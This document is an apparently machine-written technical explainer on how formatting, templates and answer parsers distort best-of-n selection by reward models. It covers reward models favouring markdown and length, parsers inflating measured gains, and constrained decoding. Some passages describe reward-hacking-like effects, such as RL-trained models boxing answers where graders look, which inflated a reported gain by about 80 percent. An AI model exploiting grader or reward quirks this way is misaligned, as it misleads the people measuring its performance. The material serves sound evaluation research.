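# How prompt templates and output formatting change which samples a reward model selects

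## Best-of-n selection and the points where formatting enters

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model, called the policy, writes n answers to one prompt, which make up the candidate pool. A second model, the reward model, takes the prompt and each answer and outputs a single number as that answer's score. The system returns the answer with the highest score. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, require only that a higher score indicate a preferable answer among answers to the same prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for training methods, and that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often run related techniques.

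Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the chatbot generates four answers (n = 4). The first explains in plain paragraphs how to chill the wax, scrape it off and iron the rest into brown paper, and it warns the reader to check the fabric label. The second gives the same steps as a bulleted list with bold headings but leaves out the warning. The third suggests a hot wash and little else. The fourth is a well-formatted list of generic stain tips. The reward model scores all four, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

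The reward model should select the first answer, but its score can also depend on features unrelated to the advice: the wording of the template around the question, a required output format such as JSON, the answer's length, or markdown styling (the headings, bullets and bold type that chat programs render from plain symbols). Changing any of these can change which answer the model selects.

### How a reward model learns its scores

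Reward models mostly learn from comparisons. An annotator looks at two answers to a prompt x and marks one as better; call the preferred answer y⁺ and the other y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the network until the annotators' actual choices come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

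L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss contains no information about why y⁺ won. If annotators liked bullet points, or if the better answers in the training data merely happened to have more of them, scoring bullets higher lowers the loss just as scoring good advice higher does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives this as the reason reward models often rely on length, formatting patterns and style.

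### Four places where format can change the result

The generation template is the text and format instructions around the question when the policy answers it. An instruction to reply in JSON changes what the policy writes, so the reward model selects from a different pool of candidates. The different pool would alter the final answer even if the reward model were perfect. Templates are also hard to compare because two templates produce pools with no answer in common, and even a fresh pool from the same template would differ.

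The scoring template is the text and any special tokens placed around the question and answer when the reward model scores them. An experimenter can change it while holding the pool of answers fixed. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored the question and answer together, the share of correct picks peaked at n = 64. When it scored the answer alone, the share peaked at n = 4 and was six percentage points lower by n = 256. A version that masked the question but kept the chat roles in place showed no significant drop, so Gui and colleagues name the changed roles and template as an important confound in attributing the drop to the missing question. With a second reward model, from the Skywork family, accuracy kept improving up to n = 256 with or without the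 question.

Even when the templates are fixed, differences in the candidates' length and markdown also change their scores. Attempts to correct for this have had mixed results. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, got better results from a best-of-n variant regularised by sentence length than from earlier regularised variants. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied a length penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains on the scores. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

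The last point where formatting enters is the grader, which measures the quality of the selected answers. The grader can be a person, a language model acting as judge, or a program that compares the final answer with a key. A judge may give credit for bullets, as the reward model does. A program that looks for a boxed answer will mark a correct answer wrong if it has no box.

### Two quantities to measure

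The selection flip rate is the share of prompts on which a format change alters which candidate the reward model selects. Measuring it requires a fixed pool of candidates, or at least a one-to-one match between the candidates before and after the change.

A flip rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. The closest measured one comes from changing the reward model rather than the format. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the same network from different random seeds and turned each into reward models using the same preference data. Within each task and model size, the standard deviation of the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at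 all three model sizes. So a format change that flips 30 percent of picks may disturb selection less than a new pretraining seed would.

Ties can produce flips even when no scores change. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers per prompt from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 distinct values, and at least two answers tied for the top score in 99 percent of cases. With random tie-breaking, two runs on identical scores would select different answers for many prompts, so the experimenter should fix the tie rule before counting flips.

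Measured gain is the grader's score for the selected answers minus its score for a randomly drawn answer. Unlike the flip rate, it reflects whether the new pick is any worse. Landesberg also divides this gain by the gain from perfect selection and calls the result recovery, which is 0 percent for a random pick and 100 percent for always finding the best candidate.

### Why a bonus that every candidate shares cancels out

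Suppose a new scoring template raises the score of every answer y to a prompt x by the same amount c(x), so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). This amount can differ between prompts.

For any two candidates yᵢ and yⱼ, r′(x, yᵢ) − r′(x, yⱼ) = r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ), because c(x) cancels. Therefore r and r′ rank the candidates in the same order, and the candidate with the highest r also has the highest r′.

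Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) give this argument in *Poolwise* and observe that it also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss. Two reward models that differ only by c(x) have the same loss, so training on preference pairs cannot determine c(x). Gui and colleagues make the stronger point that best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores. A template that doubled every score, or applied any other strictly increasing function to the scores, would not change which samples are selected.

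The difference in average reward between two templates, whether large or zero, does not show whether the selected answers changed. Formatting can change the selection only if it affects the rewards of candidates for the same prompt differently. If all four answers about candle wax used bullets and received the same bonus, the bonus would not affect which one was selected. A policy that uses markdown in half its answers therefore leaves selection more exposed to formatting effects than one that always or never uses it.

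The term c(x) no longer cancels when answers to different prompts compete with each other, as they do when a team filters training data across prompts. Lambert's textbook has a small reward table with five prompts and four answers each. Taking the best answer per prompt selects one answer from each, while taking the five highest scores overall selects two from the third prompt and none from the fifth. Adding 0.3 to every score for the fifth prompt gets two of its answers into the top five, although the ranking within that prompt is unchanged. The term also affects versions of best-of-n that stop drawing answers once a score passes a fixed threshold, because it changes how many answers the policy writes.

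### A pool of four

Give the four answers about candle wax true qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and let the reward model add 0.2 for markdown.

| Answer | Quality | Markdown bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, plain | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second, bulleted | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Third, plain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fourth, bulleted | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The reward model selects the first answer without the bonus and the second with it. The average quality of the pool is 0.65, so the gain over a random draw falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which is 60 percent of the gain without the bonus. The reward model still ranks both good answers above both poor ones, so a test that compared only the first answer with the third, or the second with the fourth, would show no errors.

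The bonus changes the pick if it is larger than the gap between the top two scores, which is 0.1 here. The fourth answer gets the same 0.2 bonus and moves past the third, but it started 0.5 behind the first and still falls well short of winning.

A grader with the same bias toward markdown would not detect any of the damage. It would score the winner 1.0 and the average candidate 0.75, for a gain of 0.25, the same as for an unbiased pick.

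### A linear model of quality and style

A simple model shows how this plays out as n grows. Let an answer's score be

r = q + βs,

where q is its quality, s is its style (how much markdown it has, say) and β is the weight that the reward model gives to style. Among answers to one prompt, q and s are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so both are in units of standard deviations. Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

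The score r is then normal with variance 1 + β², so the winning score is on average mₙ√(1 + β²). For an answer with score r, the expected quality is r/(1 + β²) and the expected style is βr/(1 + β²). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same split for a proxy reward that equals true reward plus noise: optimisation divides itself between the two in proportion to their variances. Putting the pieces together,

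expected quality of the pick = mₙ/√(1 + β²),
expected style of the pick = βmₙ/√(1 + β²).

Yu and colleagues prove the formula for quality in a slightly more general linear setting. For n = 16, mₙ is about 1.77, so with β = 0.5 the selected sample has an expected quality of about 1.58 and an expected style of about 0.79. That style value is higher than roughly 79 percent of draws, so the typical selected sample is noticeably more heavily styled than the typical candidate, even though style is unrelated to quality here.

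Using the values of mₙ in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the model gives the following for β = 0.5.

| n | mₙ | Quality of pick | Style of pick | Quality lost to style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 0.29 |

Quality and style grow in proportion to each other as n increases, because each is a fixed multiple of the expected maximum, mₙ. They grow slowly, since mₙ never exceeds √(2 log n) and is well below that bound for small n (1.77 against 2.35 at n = 16). Each fourfold increase in the number of candidates adds less than the one before. In this model, more sampling never makes the pick worse, but it doesn't reduce the style effect relative to quality either. The pick always has about 89 percent of the quality that a perfect scorer would find.

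That 89 percent is also the within-prompt correlation, which is the correlation between score and quality among answers to one prompt. In the linear model, this correlation equals recovery exactly. Landesberg's data allow a rough check. For the GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts, the within-prompt correlation was 0.27 and recovery was 21 percent, fairly close to the 27 percent the model predicts. Ties probably explain some of the gap. The pooled correlation, computed over the answers to all prompts together, was 0.47. It was higher because the judge and reference labels agreed about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to one prompt.

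In this model, a high flip rate at large n can go with a modest loss of quality. With two candidates, a scorer with β = 0 and one with β = 0.5 disagree on arctan(0.5)/π of prompts, or about 15 percent. They disagree more often as n grows, because more candidates have scores close to the top, and in the limit they almost never choose the same answer. The biased scorer still keeps 89 percent of the quality gain from selection.

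The assumption that quality and style are independent seldom holds in real data. If their correlation is 0.3, because careful answers also tend to have better layout, a reward model that ignores style (β = 0) would still select answers with an expected style of 0.3 × 1.77, or about 0.53, at n = 16. More markdown in the selected answers than in the pool therefore does not by itself show that the reward model is biased toward formatting.

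### When more candidates make the pick worse

In practice, selection curves do not always rise with n. Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question to grade-school mathematics problems and used an open reward model to select among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and had fallen to 71.5 percent by n = 512. The linear model cannot produce such a curve, so either the noise has a different distribution or something other than noise causes the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the same conclusion from its own falling curves.

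How well best-of-n works depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. Gui and colleagues analyze scores that equal bounded quality plus independent error. With normal errors, the selected answer keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, the improvement levels off. With even heavier tails, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the selected answer's quality falls back to that of a random draw. Even with normal errors, best-of-n can do worse than random selection if the errors are largest among the worst answers, which could happen if styling changed the scores of weak answers more than those of strong ones. True quality is not reliably normal either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares reference scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts with the normal distribution and finds systematic departures,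 particularly in the tails.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a rare feature earns the worst answer the highest reward. A policy gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which is 0.2, 0.3 or 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third answer scores highest despite having the lowest quality. That answer could represent a response with unusual formatting.

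With these numbers, best-of-n first raises expected quality and then lowers it. A random draw has an expected quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, because the rare answer is usually absent and the best answer is usually present, so a test at n = 4 would make this reward model look good. At n = 16, expected quality falls to 0.76. At n = 64, the pool contains the rare answer 73 percent of the time, and expected quality is 0.54, well below that of a random draw.

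This looks uncommon at moderate n, though how often it happens in practice is less clear. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. They warn against extrapolating a rising curve past the size of the pool, because a fault confined to the top 1 percent of scores has little effect on which answer is selected until n approaches 100.

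## Choosing the generation prompt and the output format

The generation template shapes the candidates before the reward model scores them. Suppose the chatbot in the candle wax example has to reply in JSON, a notation for structured data, with one field for the steps and one for warnings. Every candidate then needs text in the warnings field, so the omission that made the second answer worse than the first may disappear from the pool. The answers may also become shorter, more alike or less often correct, and some may not be valid JSON.

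An experimenter can request a format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. A constrained decoder uses a grammar for the format to check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy could generate next. It sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. Most people who constrain the decoder also describe the format in the prompt, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the decoder.

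### How a format request changes the answers

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of constrained decoding. They gave ten models questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. In the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points compared with free text. Constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6 points. It raised the share of validly formatted answers from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but this didn't improve accuracy because the scoring already gave credit for correct answers in a broken format.

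Three of the four commercial models lost little or nothing from the request. The loss depends on the policy, so an experimenter has to measure it for the one in use.

Formatting also changes the length of answers. Among roughly 110,000 pairs of answers, Lee and colleagues found that 71 percent of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question, with a median change of −162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. But shortness alone doesn't explain the errors. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) compares formats for semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a structured representation. On a Qwen model, one format scored 10.6 points lower than another that differed only in the names of its labels, while a third format, half as long, did as well as the original.

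Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in free text and then reformat its answer in a second call. The two-call method was significantly better than a single formatted call in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. It also lets an experimenter measure a selection flip rate, because reformatting each free-text candidate gives two pools that match one to one. The experimenter should still check that the second call did not change the content of any answer.

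Selection also needs candidates that differ from one another. The linear model in the previous section measured quality in standard deviations, so a template that halves the spread of quality within a pool halves the gain from selection, even if average quality stays the same. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates, which mark the user's and the assistant's turns, make a model's output more predictable, and that prompts without this structure gave the most varied answers.

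The effect of JSON on variety is harder to interpret. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", with four samples each, then repeated the test asking for JSON. Different models' answers were more alike in JSON. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41 percent of the time in plain chat and 64 percent in JSON. Enforcing the schema at the decoder added almost nothing to the effect of asking for JSON.

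But this measures agreement between models, whereas a candidate pool comes from a single model. Within each model, the number of distinct answers per sample fell only slightly on average, from 0.42 to 0.39, although for DeepSeek-V3.2 it fell from 0.56 to 0.42. A request for JSON can therefore change which answers a policy gives without making them much less varied. Parikh also found that failure to follow the format can be mistaken for diversity. One Granite model produced valid CSV only about 1 percent of the time, and its invalid replies made it seem unusually original until he excluded them.

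### Why studies of constrained decoding disagree

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that constraints have taken the blame for differences in prompts. They prove that a constraint cannot hurt under certain conditions. Fix the prompt x and the reasoning R that the policy has already written, and let y* be the correct answer in the required format, T tokens long. Let Zₜ be the total probability that the unconstrained policy gives to the permitted tokens at step t along y*. The probability of the correct answer under the constraint is then

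P_C(y* | x, R) = P(y* | x, R) / (Z₁Z₂⋯Z_T) ≥ P(y* | x, R),

because no Zₜ is larger than 1. Say the policy opens with a forbidden token 20 percent of the time and otherwise keeps to the format. A correct answer that had a probability of 0.40 now has 0.40/0.8 = 0.50.

The grammar must allow the correct answer, and the reasoning must be the same with and without the constraint. The second condition fails when the policy reasons inside the JSON object, because the constraint then applies to the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect in that case could be positive or negative.

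Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest change came from Gemma2-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When the model was asked to put its reasoning and answer in JSON, the parser accepted 0.2 percent of its outputs and it scored 0 percent. With constraints it scored 86.7 percent, though its arithmetic had not improved. The parser rejected JSON inside a markdown code fence, so a more forgiving one might have recovered much of the difference.

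Even with constraints, models often scored lower when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in free text and then gave a short JSON answer. Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4 percent on GSM8K when reasoning inside JSON and 75.8 percent when reasoning in free text first. Llama3-8B scored 2.0 and 71.0 percent, respectively, on joining the last letters of four names. Llama's gain from the constraint came from information about the task. Requiring valid JSON left its accuracy at 53.6 percent, and also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0 percent.

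*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a much less favourable result for three models of under 3 billion parameters. Compared with asking for JSON in the prompt, a hard schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent. But accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent, and the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent.

Those accuracy figures count a correct answer even if the object is malformed. If only usable objects count, accuracy is 12.0 percent without the schema and 11.0 percent with it, so nearly all of the loss disappears. On two-step arithmetic, for example, the models without the schema answered 32.2 percent of the problems correctly but gave a correct answer in a usable object for only 3.3 percent, probably because they did their working outside the object. With the schema, which left no room for working,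 they got 5.3 percent right. SmolLM2-1.7B was more accurate overall with the schema than without it.

Ray's calendar test is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every output was valid with or without the hard schema. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5 percent without the schema to 48.0 percent with it. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong; for example, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. If the unconstrained entries already satisfied the schema, the decoder should have had almost nothing to remove. But a validity check ignores spacing and field order, and a decoder's grammar may force a particular choice of each, which would change the text before the duration. Because the test used one model and nearly all the failures involved only one field, it is better evidence that valid output can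 be seriously wrong than that hard schemas generally reduce accuracy.

Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, found that enforcing JSON in the decoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-attempt accuracy from 0 to 75 percent but lowered Hermes-4-405B's from 92.5 to 35.0 percent. Hermes reached 100 percent after up to three rounds of repair, in which the model was given its output and the error message.

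Matveev suggests that constraints help weak models and hurt strong ones, but the benchmark is too small to support that. It has four data-entry cases, each run ten times at temperature 0, so the repeated runs are nearly identical. Each case is worth 25 points, and many models scored exactly 75 percent. For most of the 21 models, the constraint changed the score by five points or less. The large Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 100 percent with and without the constraint, whereas the score of the smaller Hermes-4-70B dropped by half, so the drop may be due to the Hermes family or the way the provider served it. The setting Matveev used also guarantees only that the output is a valid JSON object, not that it has the right fields.

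Much of the disagreement comes from where the policy could do its working and whether a right answer in the wrong format earned credit.

| Study | Room for working | Right answer, wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Free text first, or a JSON field | No credit |
| Ray, main test | None under the schema | Credit for accuracy, none for usability |
| Matveev | Little to work out | No credit |
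| Lee and colleagues | A reasoning field | Credit |

Constrained decoding looks better when misformatted answers get no credit, because it prevents format errors, and worse when the format leaves no room for reasoning steps. For a best-of-n experiment on reasoning problems, the safest approach is to let the policy reason in free text and constrain only the final answer. On GSM8K, this approach scored highest, or tied for highest, for all nine models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Isolating the decoder's effect also requires using the same prompt with and without the constraint.

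### Gains over a weak prompt

Prompt wording can affect a model's measured accuracy even when no special output format is required. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared a public leaderboard's standard prompt with four alternatives, using six models and seven benchmarks. Using the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by about 6 points on average and changed the model rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1 to 76.3 percent with the standard prompt, but Claude led by 80.6 to 78.4 percent when each model used its best prompt.

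Choosing the best of several prompts by their test scores slightly overstates the gain, and some of the changes in rank are within the margin of error. But the improvement clearly came mainly from asking for step-by-step reasoning, which raised average accuracy from 61.4 to 66.2 percent. Automatic searches for better instructions and examples added only 0.1 point. Any later method can therefore easily improve on a baseline prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning.

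A prompt can even help for no apparent reason. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. In a companion post, the team skipped the training and wrapped each question in meaningless LaTeX placeholder text. Performance rose by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt, almost as much as with random rewards, and beat every established prompt they tried.

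The default prompt was probably lowering the model's scores, since filler text would not have taught it mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, which makes their accuracy before training look lower than it really is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the original model when the original was properly evaluated.

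Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be an extreme case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that, given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, this model could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of them before. Testing a second policy as well, and using problems newer than both models, would show whether a prompt effect holds more widely.

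A better prompt improves both the selected answer and the random draw it is measured against. Comparing best-of-n under a new template with a single answer under an old one therefore mixes the effect of the prompt with the effect of selection. With the two Qwen prompts above, that comparison would attribute to selection a large improvement that comes from the prompt alone.

### A gain from parsing alone

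A weak prompt can also inflate the gain within one pool by producing answers that the grader's parser cannot read. Suppose the parser cannot read 20 percent of a policy's answers, and half of the rest are correct. If unreadable answers count as wrong, a random draw scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent.

Now take a selector that discards the unparseable answers and picks at random from the others. It fails to find a parseable answer only if all n candidates are unparseable, so its accuracy is

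0.5 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

That gives 48 percent at n = 2, 49.9 percent at n = 4 and, after rounding, 50 percent at n = 16. The selector gains 10 points without judging the content of any answer. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) points out that best-of-n is no better than a random choice if reward is independent of correctness. Here reward is independent of correctness among the parseable answers, yet the gain still appears.

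The calculation assumes that every prompt has the same failure rate. If all the answers to one prompt in five are unparseable and every other answer can be parsed, the baseline is still 40 percent, but the selector has no parseable answers to choose from on the bad prompts and gains nothing. The experimenter therefore needs the parse rate for each prompt, not just the average, to calculate the inflation.

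A failure rate of 20 percent is not unusual for answer extraction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that regular expressions, which are simple text patterns, failed to extract 0.1 percent of Llama-3 8B's answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 25.2 percent of its answers to GPQA, a harder set.

The best measurement of how much answer format can distort a gain comes from reinforcement learning. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) tested four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained on mathematics, on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. With answer extractors copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a single extractor that also read answers stated in ordinary text, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points. Format therefore accounted for 82 percent of the reported gain, or 77 percent when independent language models read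 the responses.

After training, the models more often put their answers where the extractors looked. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6 percent of those from the base models contained a LaTeX box, compared with 58.3 percent of those from the trained models. Asking for the box in the prompt reduced the format share only to 79 percent. However, Lyu found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter model pair trained with a different recipe.

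Best-of-n can produce the same shift without training. If a policy boxed 26.6 percent of its answers to every prompt, a pool of 16 would contain at least one boxed answer more than 99 percent of the time. A reward model that scored answers higher just for being boxed could then select a boxed one almost every time, and a grader that parsed only boxed answers would record a large gain.

### Separating parsing from judgement

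The remedy is a random-parseable baseline, which is the expected score of an answer drawn at random from the parseable candidates in each pool. It equals the share of parseable candidates that are correct, averaged over prompts, with a prompt counted as zero if it has no parseable candidates. If the reward model's picks at n = 16 in the example above are correct 58 percent of the time, the measured gain is 18 points, of which 10 come from avoiding unparseable answers and 8 from choosing among the parseable ones.

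The report should give the parse rate for both the whole pool and the selected answers. A higher rate among the selected answers suggests that selection is partly a format filter. The rate can also be lower, if the reward model prefers a full explanation in prose to the bare object that the parser expects. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of compressed prompts and answers, does not report accuracy gains where the baseline parse rate is below 95 percent. This strict rule excluded 45 of its 80 combinations of model, dataset and condition.

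Some unparseable answers are bad answers. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models* (2025) traces most extraction errors in a clinical task to text that repeated endlessly. A reward model that avoids such answers is useful, even if avoiding them takes little judgement. But a parser can also reject a good answer because of a code fence or an unexpected capital letter.

Running a strict and a lenient parser on the same stored outputs helps distinguish formatting failures from wrong answers. In *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026), a small model labelled 50 security log entries by type of threat. The labels scored 0 percent with a strict parser and 76 percent with a lenient one. Severity labels, which happened to match the strict pattern, scored 58 percent with both.

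A lenient parser also makes errors. One common rule takes the last number in the response as the answer. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that this rule almost eliminated parse failures on GSM8K, but it can replace an answer that the strict parser had read correctly with an intermediate result. The apparent advantage of one method over another also changed with the parser. Checking the parser's output by hand gives some protection. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of 500 responses, in which the parser extracted an answer from 98.7 percent of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent.

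Dropping unreadable answers from the calculation creates a different bias. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict JSON parser rejected 58.3 percent of one model's outputs, while a relaxed parser rejected 1.9 percent. With the relaxed parser, overall accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.2 percent, but accuracy on true claims whose label should have stayed true fell from 79.1 to 71.5 percent, because the strict parser had been filtering out wrong answers on those claims. Counting unreadable answers as wrong, for both the random draw and the selected answer, avoids this bias and makes the gain from parsing visible.

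These checks require the raw text of every candidate. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) has a suitable design, in which every reward model chooses from the same eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and a random choice serves as the reference. Storing the answers lets the experimenter change the parser later without sampling again.

No published study seems to have combined output format constraints with reward-model selection. The constrained decoding studies above evaluate the policy's answers without a reward model choosing among them. The closest work, *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), varies the prompt within a pool and finds that best-of-n makes fewer errors than when one prompt is repeated, provided the variations suit the task. Testing whether a required JSON format makes a reward model's choices better or worse would need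 pools in free text and in JSON for the same prompts, with the random-parseable baseline calculated for each.

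## Fixing the template in which the reward model reads each sample

After storing the candidate answers, the experimenter has to fix the exact text the reward model receives. Because the answers no longer change, any change in which one the model selects comes from the scoring template or the software that runs the model. Mistakes are easy to miss because a reward model returns a plausible score for almost any input, including a malformed one.

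### From an answer to a score

Most reward models are language models with a scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts the next token. To score one of the candle wax answers, the software goes through six steps:

1. It arranges the conversation as a list of turns, each with a role: the user's question, then the assistant's answer. In a longer conversation, the earlier turns come first.
2. The model's chat template turns the list into a single string, with markers that show where each turn starts and ends and whose it is. Some templates also insert a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions.
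3. The tokenizer splits the string into tokens and replaces each with a number. It may add a start token and an end token of its own.
4. If the sequence is longer than a set limit, the software truncates it, often from the right.
5. To score several answers in one batch, the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. An attention mask tells the network which positions to ignore.
6. The network computes a vector for every position, but the scoring layer uses only one of them: r = w · h_T, where h_T is the vector at the last token that isn't padding and w is a learned set of weights.

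That last token is usually the end marker, so the model computes the whole score at a token with no content of its own. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski swapped each answer's question for a random wrong one, which lowered the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by an average of 3.16 standard deviations. After they removed the end marker from the template, the same swap lowered the scores by only 0.51. The drop shrank for all five of their main models that have an end marker, by between 0.57 and 2.97 standard deviations. Removing the start marker changed the drop by at most 0.12. A missing end marker therefore affects the scores far more than a missing start marker, but these figures don't prove that the ranking got worse, because a template that merely compressed every score would also shrink the drop.

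Other parts of the string can change without the experimenter noticing. Two of the five main models in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) insert a default system block, so an experimenter who supplies no system prompt is still testing them with one. Dropping conversation history has a larger effect. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out everything before the last user message in 163 multi-turn conversations, the final answer's score moved by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on the model.

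Some models also output several scores. ArmoRM-8B, for example, predicts scores for 19 qualities and combines them into one. Its published benchmark results use the combined score, but an experimenter could instead select on the helpfulness score alone, which might pick a different answer.

### Errors that give no warning

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how several of these steps failed. RewardBench is a benchmark and toolkit that measures agreement, the share of answer pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled as better. A user reported that one model's agreement on the same data was 42.9 percent when the software scored one example at a time, 47.6 percent when it scored two and 48.0 percent when it scored three.

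The RewardBench team found more than one cause. Batch scoring did not work for DeBERTa-type models. Five copies of the same text, scored together, received five different scores between −2.74 and −1.98, with no error message. A model of another type gave all five copies the same score.

Truncation caused a different fault in one Mistral-based reward model. Its tokenizer cut off the end of long inputs and then did not add an end token, even though it was set to add one. This fault is worse in best-of-n than its effect on average agreement would suggest, because only the longest candidates lose their ending. The error therefore differs between answers to the same prompt and does not cancel out.

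The same model used one token both as padding and as the end token, which makes it easier for the code to take the score from the wrong position. The team moved the padding to the left and turned truncation off, which reduced the variation but did not remove it. One fairly strong model still scored 76.4, 77.1 and 77.6 percent with batch sizes of 1, 5 and 20. Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3 percent as unavoidable for most results of this kind.

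The user's report was about beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, which the user had also run with the wrong chat template. The team tested the model on 985 prompts with both templates.

| Template | Agreement across batch sizes | Mean score, better answer | Mean score, worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.2–46.1% | 3.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 46.5–47.9% | 2.68 | 2.77 |

In another set of runs with the wrong template and without the two fixes, agreement was 43.1 percent with a batch size of 1 and 47.7 percent with a batch size of 5.

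The model's name identifies it as a cost model, which should give higher scores to more harmful answers. Agreement below 50 percent is therefore expected, and the sign of the scores needs reversing before use. Without this change, best-of-n would return the answer with the highest predicted cost. Apart from ties, reversing the sign turns an agreement of a into 1 − a, so the wrong template's slightly higher raw agreement becomes slightly lower. The correct template then gives about 54 to 55 percent agreement, and the wrong one about 52 to 53.5 percent.

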